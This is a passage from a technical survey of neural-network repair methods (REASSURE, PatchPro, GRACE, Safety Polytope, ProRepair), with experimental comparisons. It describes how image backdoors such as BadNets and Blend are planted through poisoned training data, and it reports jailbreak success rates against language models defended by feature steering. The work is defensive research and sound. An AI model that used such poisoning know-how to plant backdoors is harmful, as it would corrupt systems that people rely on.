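Unlike the methods described so far, run-time methods keep the network's weights fixed and add a component that acts only on certain inputs. REASSURE and PatchPro add a correction to the network's output, GRACE replaces a feature with a stored one, and Safety Polytope moves a language model's features back inside a learned boundary.

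### A patch for one linear region

Inputs that activate the same ReLU units form a linear region, where the network's output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. REASSURE, Fu and Li's patch method, corrects the output for a bad input by adding another function of this form to the output throughout that input's region.

Their example network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

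f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),

which must stay between 0 and 2. The input (0.9, 0.9) gives 1.7 + 0.9 = 2.6, which is too high. Both units are on, so the region contains the inputs with x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 and 2x₁ ≥ x₂. There, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which ranges from 0 to 3.

REASSURE builds the patch in four steps:

1. It finds the region from the on/off states of the units at the bad input. Each unit contributes one inequality.
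2. It solves a linear program for a patch function p that brings every output in the region into the allowed range. Among such functions, it picks one whose largest absolute value on the region is as small as possible.
3. It builds a support network g, a small ReLU network that outputs 1 on the region and drops to 0 a short distance outside.
4. It adds ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K) to the original output, where K is at least as large as |p| for every possible input. This sum equals p where g is 1, and 0 where g is 0.

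In the example, scaling the outputs on the region by two thirds turns the range 0 to 3 into 0 to 2. The patch function is therefore p = −(3x₁ + x₂ − 1)/3, and the output at (0.9, 0.9) becomes 1.73. The paper gives a simpler patch, −½x₁ − ½x₂, but it lowers the output at the corner (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3, which is outside the allowed range.

A constant γ sets how quickly the patch fades. The support network reaches 0 once an input violates one of the region's inequalities by 1/γ, which is 0.1 in the example. At (0.5, 1), on the edge of the region, the patch lowers the output from 1.5 to 1. At (0.475, 1), the support has fallen to 0.5 and the patch already contributes nothing, so the output is the original 1.475. Keeping the correction local requires a steep change at the region's edge, so the patched output changes by 0.475 between these two inputs, compared with 0.025 for the original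 output.

### What REASSURE guarantees

Fu and Li prove that REASSURE is sound and complete. A patch always exists because the patch function can cancel the original function on the region and replace it with any acceptable constant.

This argument assumes that one property applies to the whole region. REASSURE would also fail on the infeasible APRNN example, whose three inputs lie in one linear region but have conflicting limits.

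Another theorem shows that if γ is large enough, the repair doesn't change the output on any region that doesn't touch the repaired one, and neighboring regions that met the property still meet it. The proof establishes that such a γ exists but not how large it must be, and Fu and Li leave that calculation to future work.

When several bad regions touch, REASSURE applies the first patch to all of them, then adds the difference between the second patch and the first to all but the first region, and so on. Adding the regions' patches together would correct the shared points twice.

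### Why a local patch generalizes poorly

Fu and Li used REASSURE to repair 100 errors that a digit classifier made on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, a gain almost exactly accounted for by the 100 repaired images. The patches did hardly any harm to the other images, but they didn't correct many further errors either. In the same test, accuracy fell to 96.1% with PRDNN and to 81.9% with fine-tuning. REASSURE also changed the answers for all 100 secret images in the ownership-mark network of Goldberger and colleagues, and test accuracy stayed at 96.8%.

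The patch doesn't generalize because the regions are so small. A classifier with hundreds of ReLU units divides its input space into a huge number of regions, and a slightly different image usually switches at least one unit on or off. This puts the image in a different region, which the patch doesn't cover.

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, which introduces PatchPro, measured this effect on adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly to make the network fail. REASSURE corrected every listed image it had time to process. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a small fully connected classifier was right on only 7% to 11% of other adversarial versions of the same images. With changes of up to 0.3, it was right on less than 1%. A convolutional network was right on about half when the limit was 0.05.

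REASSURE can also start the patch at an intermediate layer. The patch then covers a region of feature space, so inputs that look quite different can share a correction if their features are similar. The repair is still sound and complete, but it is local only in feature space. Fu and Li tried this on a modified AlexNet, an image network, with ten classes. After 50 repairs, accuracy had fallen from 83.1% to 81.3%, compared with 68.9% for PRDNN. They expect feature-space patches to generalize better but didn't measure this.

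Starting the patch from the intermediate layer also makes it much smaller. Each repair added about 500,000 parameters on average, while a patch starting from the image would need about 500 million, far more than the 60 million in the network itself.

Evidence conflicts on whether repairs stay local in practice. Fu and Li repaired 87 bad regions in a simplified aircraft-advice network. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, and the repair didn't damage any of the 79 correct regions they checked. But in the PatchPro tests on 35 ACAS Xu networks, REASSURE changed an average of 85% of the predictions on separate test inputs. Such a large change is surprising given the locality theorem. γ may have been too small, but the paper doesn't explain the result. A network's owner should measure side effects even when a theorem limits them.

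### PatchPro: one module for each neighborhood

PatchPro lets the owner choose the size of the region. The region is usually the neighborhood of a clean image, which contains every image whose pixels each differ from the clean image's by at most r. An indicator compares an incoming image with the stored clean images. If the image lies in one of their neighborhoods, the indicator switches on that neighborhood's patch module, usually a single linear layer. The system then adds the module's output to the original scores.

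PatchPro trains each module with DeepPoly, a form of linear bound propagation. For each wrong class, DeepPoly calculates an upper bound on how far that class's score can exceed the correct class's score anywhere in the neighborhood. The loss is the sum of the positive bounds, so a loss of zero proves that the network classifies every input in the neighborhood correctly. If training doesn't bring the loss to zero, PatchPro splits the neighborhood in half along the pixel with the most influence on the loss and continues training with tighter bounds on each half.

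On three networks that classify digits, PatchPro repaired between 50 and 1,000 neighborhoods at a time, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Separate modules were essential. On two CIFAR-10 networks, a single module used for all the neighborhoods corrected only 8% to 18% of the listed images.

These classifiers must give every image in a neighborhood the same class, so a simpler method could provide the same guarantee without any training, by using an indicator to recognize the neighborhood and returning its stored class. A patch is more useful when the property allows more than one answer, as with an ACAS Xu rule that forbids one piece of advice but doesn't specify which other to give. PatchPro corrected all the listed violations of such a rule in the 35 networks without changing any predictions on the test inputs, and took about 21 seconds per network.

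PatchPro also reuses its modules for images outside every stored neighborhood, switching on all the modules trained for the class that the original network predicts. In the reported results, two CIFAR-10 networks scored 93.4% and 88.3% on test images under a strong attack, the same as their accuracy without an attack.

However, PatchPro chose the modules from the clean image before the attack and kept them for the whole neighborhood. A deployed system may receive only the attacked image. The original network would then predict the wrong class, and PatchPro would switch on modules that favor that class. The paper suggests using a separate detector to find the true class. Without one, the scores are weak evidence that PatchPro protects images the system has never received in clean form.

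For large networks, PatchPro attaches the modules to features near the output. It collects the features of many attacked images from a neighborhood, draws the smallest box around them and trains the module on that box. This version has no proof, because an attack outside the sample can produce a feature outside the box. Unlike ProRepair's proxy box, which marks where features should go, this box estimates where they will land.

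### GRACE: replacing a feature with a stored one

The third method acts on the feature itself. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, designed GRACE for language models that need a long series of corrections after deployment. GRACE attaches a codebook to one layer, and each entry has three parts:

- a key, which is the feature that a faulty input produced just before the layer
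- a radius, which sets how close another feature must be to trigger the entry
- a value, which replaces the layer's output when the entry is triggered.

For each new input, GRACE finds the key nearest to the input's feature. If the distance is less than that key's radius, GRACE passes the key's stored value to the next layer. Otherwise, the original layer runs.

GRACE learns the value by gradient descent, usually in 100 steps, until the later layers turn it into the right answer. The value resembles the target feature that Ma and colleagues found by gradient descent in their comparison with the proxy box, but GRACE stores the value and inserts it when needed instead of training the extractor to produce it.

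A new correction can fall close to an old one. Suppose an existing key has radius 1, new entries also start with radius 1, and the new faulty feature is 1.5 away from the key, so the two balls would overlap. If both inputs need the same answer, GRACE increases the old radius to 2 and adds no entry. If they need different answers, it adds an entry and sets both radii to 0.75, half the distance between the keys. Enlarging the old ball saves memory, but the ball grows in every direction, including directions with no observed errors.

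Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three older language models. In the table, higher scores are better for the first two tasks. The third task uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Task and model | Ordinary test data, before and after | Inputs to correct, before and after | Corrections | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, T5 | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.31 / 0.96 | 1,000 | 137 |
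| Sorting court documents, BERT | 0.99 / 0.81 | 0.55 / 0.82 | 381 | 252 |
| Writing biographies, GPT-2 XL | 15.98 / 15.84 | 132.7 / 7.14 | 1,392 | 1,341 |

These were strong results at the time, since earlier editing methods often failed after a few corrections. But accuracy on ordinary court documents fell by 18 points, so keeping the weights fixed doesn't by itself protect other inputs. If a ball is too large, the method can replace the features of documents the model already classified correctly.

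GRACE also corrects each fact in isolation. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic from swine flu to COVID would not update its answer about the second-to-last pandemic.

### GRACE as a baseline in 2026

Newer tests on larger models show the opposite problem. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) measured how often a model gave the new answer to the edited question, gave it to a rephrased version, and left unrelated answers unchanged. On LLaMA-3.1-8B after 1,000 edits, GRACE scored 0.99, 0.05 and 1.00, so its edits worked for the original wording but rarely for rephrased questions.

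In these tests, GRACE scored between 0.01 and 0.06 on rephrased questions for every model. The paper's text gives its score on the edited questions as at least 0.99 for every model, but the tables show only 0.41 to 0.61 for two of them, which have 20 and 32 billion parameters.

Fang and colleagues attribute GRACE's weakness on rephrased questions to the way it measures distance. Rephrasing a question can change both the length and the direction of the feature vector, and they argue that the direction carries most of the meaning. HoReN, their codebook method, scales every key and feature to length 1 and compares only directions. With the rest of the method fixed, this change raised the score on rephrased questions from 0.07 to 0.33.

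HoReN then moves the incoming feature a tenth of the way toward a weighted average of the keys, in which the closest keys count most. This step, adapted from a type of memory model called a Hopfield network, raised the score to 0.93. When one key dominates the average, the step raises a cosine similarity of 0.76 with that key to about 0.80. Slightly lowering the matching threshold would have a similar effect on such a feature, so testing different thresholds would help show how much the step itself contributes.

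HoReN kept all three scores above 0.89 after 50,000 edits on this set of questions. On a harder set, where the questions whose answers should have stayed the same shared people and relations with the edited facts, it left only 63% to 68% of those answers unchanged. Recognizing more rephrased versions of an edited question makes it harder to avoid changing the answers to questions that are merely similar.

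### Safety Polytope: steering away from learned danger

The fourth method has no list of faulty inputs to recognize. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn a general boundary between safe and unsafe features. Their method, called Safety Polytope or SaP, takes a language model's feature at one layer and passes it through a small encoder. It then checks a set of linear constraints,

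φₖ · e(h) ≤ ξₖ for every k,

where h is the feature, e is the encoder, and training sets the vectors φₖ and the thresholds ξₖ. A feature counts as safe only if it meets all the constraints.

The training data are texts that people or attack tests have labeled as safe or unsafe. The loss pushes each safe example to meet every constraint with a margin and each unsafe example to break at least one. The labels don't name the type of harm, but the constraints partly specialized, with one reacting strongly to text about kidnapping and another to sexual content.

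SaP checks the constraints before the model generates each token. If the feature breaks one, SaP looks for the smallest change that satisfies them all and passes the changed feature to the later layers. Suppose the encoder left features unchanged and the only constraint was h₁ + 2h₂ ≤ 1. For the feature (1, 1), the left side is 3. SaP measures the size of a change by adding up the absolute changes to the components, so the smallest correction lowers h₂ by 1, whereas lowering h₁ alone would require a change of 2. Real models have thousands of components and a nonlinear encoder, so SaP takes only a few steps toward the solution and may stop outside the safe region.

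Chen and colleagues trained SaP on prompts from the three most effective attacks on each model and tested it on nine attacks. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% / 0.26% | at most 0.1 points |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% / 3.25% | at most 0.1 points |
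| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% / 11.81% | almost none |

MMLU questions are mostly harmless, so the stable scores are good evidence that SaP seldom interferes with ordinary questions. They are weaker evidence about the quality of the text it does steer. Chen and colleagues found that steering often made Ministral-8B produce incoherent text under attack. An incoherent answer also counts as a failed attack, so part of the improvement may come from useless answers.

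The method needed about 20 to 30 constraints for its best defense. Uehara, Imai and colleagues reduced this number in a July 2026 follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*. They first used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a feature as a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and then trained separate constraints for each of 14 types of harm. On Qwen3.5-9B, two constraints worked best for 12 of the 14 types, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%.

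On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy on text about child abuse fell from 93.1% with five constraints from a random start to 83.3% with two from the autoencoder. Uehara and colleagues tested only whether the constraints classify text correctly and ran no attacks, so it is unknown whether two constraints per type are also enough for steering.

### Learned regions and verified regions

SaP's safe region and ProRepair's proxy box are both target regions in feature space. ProRepair uses the head's weights to verify its box, whereas SaP fits its region to labeled examples. SaP's region mislabeled about 9% of held-out examples for Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B, and 16% for Qwen2-1.5B.

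The difference matters most for features that no example has produced. Steering creates features that the model's earlier layers might never produce, and labeled data contain few or none of them. An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that this is a problem in practice. They trained an ordinary neural classifier on the same labels and steered with it instead of the polytope. For Llama2-7B, the classifier was more accurate than the polytope on held-out examples (97% versus 91%) but defended the model less well. A boundary can separate the known examples well without giving good directions for moving a feature. A proxy box doesn't depend on examples, so its proof also covers features that no input has produced.

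But verification needs a property that can be written as inequalities on the outputs. Whether an answer helps someone commit a crime depends on the meaning of the whole text, which no inequality on next-token scores can express. Learning the region from labels is a practical way to handle such a requirement, though the region can be wrong in places nobody has checked.

### Triggers, proofs and costs

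| | REASSURE | PatchPro | GRACE | Safety Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | input or feature lies in a repaired linear region | input lies in a stored neighborhood | feature lies within a key's radius | feature breaks a learned constraint |
| What is proved | the property holds on the whole region | the right output throughout the neighborhood, except in the feature-space version | nothing in advance, though the owner can run each corrected input | nothing |
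| Outside the trigger | unchanged beyond a thin edge, if γ is large enough | modules for the predicted class, if the owner reuses them | original layer runs | original feature continues |
| Growth in cost | one patch per region | one module per neighborhood | at most one entry per correction | no growth with each failure, but steering takes extra work |

The time to build the corrections can limit the first two methods. On the small digit classifier, with pixel changes of up to 0.05, REASSURE took 381 seconds for 50 repairs and 3,812 seconds for 500, and it did not finish 1,000 within the 10,000-second limit. PatchPro took 14 seconds for 50 and 757 seconds for 1,000. On VGG19, a much larger image network, PatchPro needed about an hour and a half for 1,000 neighborhoods, even without a proof.

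GRACE takes fewer resources to extend because each entry holds only a key, a value and a radius. With about 4,500 entries, the small T5 model took 1.32 times as long to answer as the original, and this ratio stayed about the same as the codebook grew. GRACE compares a feature with all the keys in parallel, so the delay should remain steady until the codebook no longer fits in memory.

Stored corrections are also easy to undo. An owner can delete a harmful GRACE entry, which restores the original behavior for the features it covered unless another entry applies. ProRepair mixes all its corrections into the same extractor weights, so removing one means going back to the old network and repairing the remaining inputs again. However, stored corrections offer little protection once the weights are public, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the corrections.

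## How much accuracy the repairs keep on other inputs

ProRepair changes weights that every input passes through, whereas a run-time correction acts only when triggered. The network's owner therefore has to measure how many previously correct answers a repair makes wrong. Ma and colleagues measured this in two point-wise experiments, one on image networks with backdoors and one on digit classifiers that fail on corrupted images.

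### Planting and repairing the backdoors

An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and usually relabeling them as one chosen class. The trained network then assigns that class to images with the trigger. An owner who got the network from someone else may not notice the backdoor until the trigger appears in an image during use.

The main tests used three attacks, each of which altered 10% of the training images:

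- BadNets puts a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in the bottom right corner.
- Blend mixes a fixed pattern of random noise into the whole image, at a strength of 20%.
- TrojanNN overlays a reversed watermark.

Ma and colleagues planted each backdoor in two types of network, ResNet18 and VGG, on four image datasets: house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs (GTSRB), and photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 classes (CIFAR-100). For each of the 24 combinations, they added the trigger to the test images, set 1,000 of these aside for repair and kept the rest to measure repair generalization. The repair set was 50 misclassified images drawn at random from the 1,000. A repair had to restore each image's true class, which is harder than avoiding the attacker's class.

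The evaluation compares ProRepair with four other methods. PRDNN and APRNN solve linear programs, SEAM makes the network forget and relearn, and I-REPAIR fine-tunes selected weights. REASSURE is left out because it doesn't directly support networks of this size. The table averages the published scores over the combinations that each method completed.

| Method | Repairs completed | Listed images corrected | Accuracy loss elsewhere (points) | Unseen backdoored images correct | Time (seconds) |
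|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 24 of 24 | 100% | 1.9 | 72.8% | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| PRDNN | 21 of 24 | 100% | 42.3 | 18.1% | 875 to 23,059 |
| APRNN | 22 of 24 | 100% | 35.2 | 15.9% | 142 to 1,748 |
| SEAM | 24 of 24 | 75.9% | 32.8 | 35.2% | 0.4 to 6.7 |
| I-REPAIR | 24 of 24 | 34.8% | 7.0 | 19.5% | 1.2 to 24.9 |

Before repair, the networks classified an average of 5.9% of the backdoored images correctly. Most of these probably already belonged to the attacker's class. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test set, accuracy before repair was 10% to 12%. After I-REPAIR tried to remove the Blend backdoor from the two CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was still exactly 10% and none of the 50 listed images was classified correctly, so the backdoor had probably survived intact.

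According to the paper's text, ProRepair takes no more than 2 seconds per repair and is 160 to 2,000 times faster than the other provable methods. However, the results include two repairs of 2.1 seconds and one of 2.3, and the published times imply speed-ups from about 80 to about 19,000 times. Neither correction changes the ranking.

### Easy and hard cases for ProRepair

ProRepair's results depended heavily on the dataset. Each row below averages six repairs.

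| Dataset | Accuracy loss elsewhere (points) | Backdoored images correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.9 | 7.2% / 82.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.9 | 3.1% / 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 10.8% / 72.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.1 | 2.7% / 46.1% |

The repair worked best against the white square on traffic signs with ResNet18. Accuracy on clean signs fell by 0.05 points, and the repaired network correctly classified 98.44% of unseen signs with the square. Clean accuracy fell most with the Blend attack on CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, from 75.5% to 70.57%, and the repaired network correctly classified only 32.79% of unseen backdoored images. The lowest accuracy on unseen backdoored images, 29.46%, was for the same attack and dataset with VGG.

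The white square was the easiest trigger to repair. Averaged over all datasets and networks, ProRepair correctly classified 85.7% of unseen images with the square, compared with 68.1% for Blend and 64.6% for TrojanNN. On the three datasets other than CIFAR-100, the repaired networks' accuracy with the square was within 2.5 points of their accuracy without it. This may be because a small square in a fixed place produces activations that few clean images share, so the extractor can change its response to the square without changing much else. Blend alters every pixel, which probably makes triggered images harder to separate from clean ones.

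A small drop in accuracy can be a large relative increase in errors. Repairing Blend on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.39 percentage points, which nearly doubled the error rate, from 5.2% to 9.6%.

### Where other methods kept more accuracy

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the linear programs sometimes preserved more accuracy than ProRepair. After the BadNets repair, accuracy was 92.87% with APRNN, 92.44% with PRDNN and 90.50% with ProRepair. After the TrojanNN repair, it was 92.76% with APRNN and 92.13% with ProRepair. However, both linear programs corrected far fewer unseen backdoored images. After the BadNets repair, they classified 30% and 37% of these images correctly, compared with 90% for ProRepair.

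I-REPAIR also kept more accuracy than ProRepair in three combinations, but in two of these it had corrected none of the 50 listed images. The third comparison, on traffic signs with VGG and TrojanNN, is fairer because I-REPAIR corrected 49 of the 50. It kept 96.32% accuracy there, against 96.13% for ProRepair, but it classified 43% of unseen backdoored signs correctly, against 74% for ProRepair.

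The two linear-programming methods, PRDNN and APRNN, lost far more accuracy on VGG than on ResNet18. PRDNN lost an average of 14 percentage points on ResNet18 and 63 on VGG, and APRNN lost 12 and 63. In the worst case, APRNN met its guarantee on all 50 listed images but made a traffic-sign network unusable by reducing its accuracy from 97.6% to 5.42%.

### Two harder attacks

Ma and colleagues then tried two attacks that are harder to deal with. They tested the all-to-all version of BadNets on CIFAR-10. In this version, the white square shifts each class to the next one, so there is no single target class. They also tested the SIG attack on traffic signs. SIG adds a wave pattern to 80% of the training images in the target class and leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

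ProRepair again corrected all 50 listed images on both types of network. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average, and the largest drop was 4.67 points, for SIG on ResNet18. The repaired networks correctly classified 87% and 74% of unseen backdoored images for all-to-all, and 70% and 60% for SIG.

The linear programs kept more accuracy than ProRepair in the all-to-all test. On ResNet18, APRNN lost 0.07 points and PRDNN lost 0.11, while ProRepair lost 1.53. On VGG, PRDNN lost 0.28 points and ProRepair lost 1.81. APRNN found no repair on VGG. But with SIG, both linear programs lost more than 60 points on both networks.

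PRDNN's results with VGG on CIFAR-10 are hard to explain. With the same white square, it lost 54.9 points of accuracy when the square sent every image to one class, but only 0.28 when it shifted each class to the next. The difference may come from the attack, the settings, or both. PRDNN edits one layer, which the experimenter has to choose. Ma and colleagues tried to pick the best-performing layer for each competing method, but they don't list their choices, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the choice of layer.

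### Corrupted digits

The second experiment used MNIST-C, the dataset of corrupted handwritten digits that supplied the foggy 7. Mu and Gilmer (2019) chose its 15 corruptions from a list of 31. They set each one at a strength that makes networks fail while people can still read the digit, and they dropped corruptions that caused much the same failures as others.

Ma and colleagues repaired three digit classifiers, named 6×100, 9×100 and 9×200 for the number and width of their layers. For each corruption, they used 100 misclassified digits as the repair set and 9,000 other corrupted digits to measure generalization. Across all networks and corruptions, accuracy on clean digits fell by 1.76 percentage points with ProRepair, 8.97 with APRNN and 10.39 with PRDNN. It did not fall with REASSURE, which patches one linear region at a time. After repair, accuracy on unseen corrupted digits was 85%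 with ProRepair, 71.8% with APRNN and 67.2% with PRDNN. Repairs took an average of 1.8 seconds with ProRepair, 9 with PRDNN, 269 with APRNN and more than 4,000 with REASSURE.

The table gives some of the results for the 6×100 network, which had 96.29% accuracy on clean digits before repair. Each method's cells show the drop in clean-digit accuracy in percentage points, then the repaired network's accuracy on unseen corrupted digits.

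| Corruption | Correct before repair | ProRepair | PRDNN | APRNN | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 23.20% | 1.75 / 81.93 | 6.88 / 30.03 | 2.64 / 56.21 | 0 / 23.20 |
| Brightness | 39.89% | 0.98 / 83.49 | 1.45 / 45.31 | 2.69 / 65.78 | 0 / 39.89 |
| Motion blur | 73.41% | 2.58 / 87.76 | 7.98 / 73.91 | 5.05 / 78.59 | 0 / 73.41 |
| Glass blur | 92.67% | 1.87 / 92.88 | 1.52 / 91.22 | 2.63 / 90.90 | 0 / 92.69 |
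| Average of all 15 | 75.26% | 0.69 / 88.08 | 2.53 / 76.71 | 2.85 / 80.25 | 0 / 75.39 |

PRDNN and APRNN lost less than 3 points of accuracy on this network. Their overall average losses are much higher, so they must have lost roughly 14 and 12 points on the two deeper ones. With glass blur, both also made the network less accurate on unseen blurred digits.

ProRepair raised accuracy on clean digits in four of the 15 cases, by up to 0.98 points. In all four, the network already classified at least 94% of the corrupted digits correctly. The ones it got wrong were probably hard to read even without the corruption, so correcting them also helped with clean digits.

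The 15 cases don't quite match the dataset. They include "identity", which leaves the digit unchanged, and omit "translate", which moves the digit within the frame. Translation was the hardest corruption for the ordinary convolutional network that Mu and Gilmer tested, which got 56.33% of shifted digits right, compared with 99.22% of clean ones. The averages may therefore leave out the hardest case.

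The fog result also depends heavily on the choice of network. Mu and Gilmer's convolutional network correctly classified 91.68% of foggy digits without repair, while 6×100 reached only 81.93% after a repair. Fine-tuning on foggy training digits raised the convolutional network's accuracy to 99.29%. An owner who can switch to a better architecture should probably do so before repairing the current one.

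REASSURE's zero loss is less impressive because a plain lookup table achieves it too. Tao and colleagues compared REASSURE with a table that stores the right answer for each listed digit. On three networks that classify digits, both methods had zero loss and zero generalization. The table took less than a second to build, while REASSURE took between 8 minutes and more than 4 hours.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

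Whether a repair improves the network overall depends on how often the fault occurs. Let p be the share of inputs that have the fault, G the repair generalization and L the accuracy loss on the rest. If every error is equally costly, the repair reduces the total number of errors when

p · G > (1 − p) · L, which is the same as p > L / (L + G).

For fog on the 6×100 network, L is 1.75 and G is 58.73, so the repair raises overall accuracy once about 3% of the digits are foggy. For glass blur, L is 1.87 but G is only 0.21, so about 90% of the digits would have to be blurred before the repair raised overall accuracy. ProRepair corrects all 100 listed digits in both cases, but an owner would normally want only the fog repair.

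The same calculation gives 13% for the worst backdoor case, Blend on CIFAR-100 with ResNet18. Frequency is a poor guide there, because an attacker chooses when the trigger appears and will use it where it does the most harm. An owner may reasonably accept 5 more errors per 100 ordinary images to remove a backdoor, but the repaired network in this case still misclassified two thirds of the backdoored images.

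### More repaired inputs and other activation functions

Ma and colleagues varied the repair set from 10 to 100 images for backdoors and from 10 to 250 for corrupted digits. ProRepair's accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed stable, and its repairs generalized considerably even from small sets. The linear programs generalized better as the backdoor repair set grew, but they also more often ran out of memory or had no solution. Each extra CIFAR-100 image adds 99 inequalities that the linear program's new weights must satisfy, while ProRepair needs one more box search and one more term in the loss.

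They also gave SEAM and I-REPAIR different amounts of clean data, from 1% to 5% of the training set. On the Blend attack, neither more clean images nor more failures helped I-REPAIR.

Another test replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, GELU or tanh in networks with the BadNets backdoor. Leaky ReLU lets a small part of each negative value through, while GELU and tanh are smooth curves. ProRepair corrected every listed image in all six combinations of activation function and dataset.

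| Activation function | Accuracy on GTSRB, before and after | Unseen backdoored signs correct | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, before and after | Unseen backdoored photographs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | 97.32% / 97.48% | 92.24% | 91.87% / 90.00% | 88.82% |
| GELU | 97.50% / 96.07% | 92.16% | 90.83% / 88.96% | 74.02% |
| Tanh | 97.35% / 95.95% | 95.58% | 89.32% / 85.46% | 82.28% |

PRDNN and APRNN are not in this test because their software supports only ReLU in networks of this size. Tao and colleagues tried APRNN on small digit classifiers with smoother activation functions. With GELU, repairing one foggy digit lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, but repairing 100 lowered it by 42.21. With Hardswish, another smooth alternative to ReLU, repairing 100 digits lowered it by 25.28 points. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but ProRepair seems to have an advantage with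 smooth functions, since gradient descent doesn't need the network to be linear in the weights it changes.

The comparison did include SEAM and I-REPAIR, but one set of their scores looks wrong. On traffic signs, their six scores for the Leaky ReLU network match those for the ReLU version of VGG in the main experiment to two decimal places. The two networks had different accuracies before repair, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

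### What average accuracy leaves out

The accuracy loss is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many right answers a repair breaks. You and colleagues measured that share directly, and for I-REPAIR it averaged 4.05% of the test inputs. There is no such figure for ProRepair, but the published scores give limits. If b is the share of answers newly broken and c the share newly corrected, then L = b − c. Since c can't be larger than the original error rate e,

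L ≤ b ≤ L + e.

For the traffic-sign network that lost 0.05 points, e was 1.4%, so the repair broke between 0.05% and 1.45% of the answers, which is a useful limit. For Blend on CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, e was 24.5%, so the repair broke between 4.93% and 29.43% of the answers. The true figure is unlikely to be near the top of that range, but nothing in the method or the results rules it out.

An average can also hide a large loss of accuracy in one class. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so a loss of 4.93 points means 493 more errors. That could be about five more errors in every class, or complete failure on nearly five classes. Backdoor repair may cause an uneven loss because it pulls images away from the attacker's class, so accuracy may fall most on ordinary images that really belong to that class. Ma and colleagues don't report accuracy by class. The owner of a network that reads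 traffic signs should check its accuracy on stop signs before the average.

Clean test images don't represent all the inputs a network will receive. A repair for fog might make the network worse on digits with a stripe through them, but the experiments didn't test whether repairing one corruption reduces accuracy on another. Mu and Gilmer found this kind of harm in ordinary training. When they fine-tuned their convolutional network on every corruption in their list except stripes, its accuracy on striped digits fell from 91.47% to 75.36%.

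A repair can also change how well a network resists adversarial attacks. In tests by You and colleagues, REASSURE broke only 0.14% of a digit-reading network's answers, but attacks on the repaired network succeeded 89.2% of the time, about a tenth more often than before the repair.

You and colleagues suggest combining the old and repaired networks to reduce such side effects, for example by averaging their confidence in each class. This worked in five trials with other repair methods. With ProRepair, averaging could undo the repair, because the old network may be very confident in its wrong answer while the repaired one is right by only a small margin. The owner would have to check the combined system on every listed input again.

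### How far to trust the comparison

All the head-to-head scores come from the team that designed ProRepair, which had more reason to tune its own method well than to tune the others. The scores that Tao and colleagues reported for APRNN, which they designed, provide a partial check. On fog, the two sets of results agree fairly well. APRNN lost 2.64 points on the 6×100 network in the ProRepair experiments, and between 1.28 and 2.72 points on three similar networks in its designers' tests.

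The two teams report very different accuracy losses for APRNN on larger networks. When Tao and colleagues used it on ResNet152 and VGG19, accuracy never fell by more than 1.33 points, even when the repair set held natural photographs that networks commonly get wrong. In Ma and colleagues' backdoor tests, accuracy fell by 35 points on average. Backdoored images may be harder for APRNN. Ma and colleagues point out that APRNN and PRDNN keep the pattern of active units fixed, while backdoors often work through a few unusually active units. But they also let both methods change each weight by up to 10 and edit only some rows of a layer, and other settings might have reduced accuracy less. The size of ProRepair's lead depends on these factors, although its own accuracy losses don't.

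The comparison is also uneven because SEAM and I-REPAIR received some clean data and ProRepair received none. This makes ProRepair's lead more impressive for a network owner who has no clean data, but the comparison is less informative for an owner who has some, because SEAM generally improved with more clean data and the experiments didn't test ProRepair with clean images in its loss.

Both experiments also take their repair images from the test set, which You and colleagues warn can make results look better than they are. The risk is small here because the images used to measure generalization are separate from the repair images, and the clean versions of the repaired images make up at most 1% of the 10,000-image clean test set. A more serious gap is that the main results have no error margins. They don't show how much the scores vary across different random choices of the 50 or 100 failures,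 so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

The networks are small by current standards, and none handles more than 100 classes. You et al. found that the methods they tested generally performed worse on larger models, and it is unknown whether ProRepair would too.

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated these experiments or used ProRepair as a baseline. Underline (2026), a site that hosts conference talks, lists a ProRepair talk at AAAI 2026, but the abstract contains no new results. ProF, the fairness method by Ma and colleagues, also adjusts the extractor, but it comes partly from the same team and addresses a different fault. The code, datasets and repaired models are public, so another group could rerun the comparison with its own settings for the competing methods and report accuracy for each class.

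## Extending the repair from single inputs to whole input regions

Most of the repairs described so far correct a finite list of inputs. Region-wise repair has to correct every input in a continuous range, such as all possible positions of a distant aircraft, so it needs a proof instead of tests.

### Why correct corners are not enough

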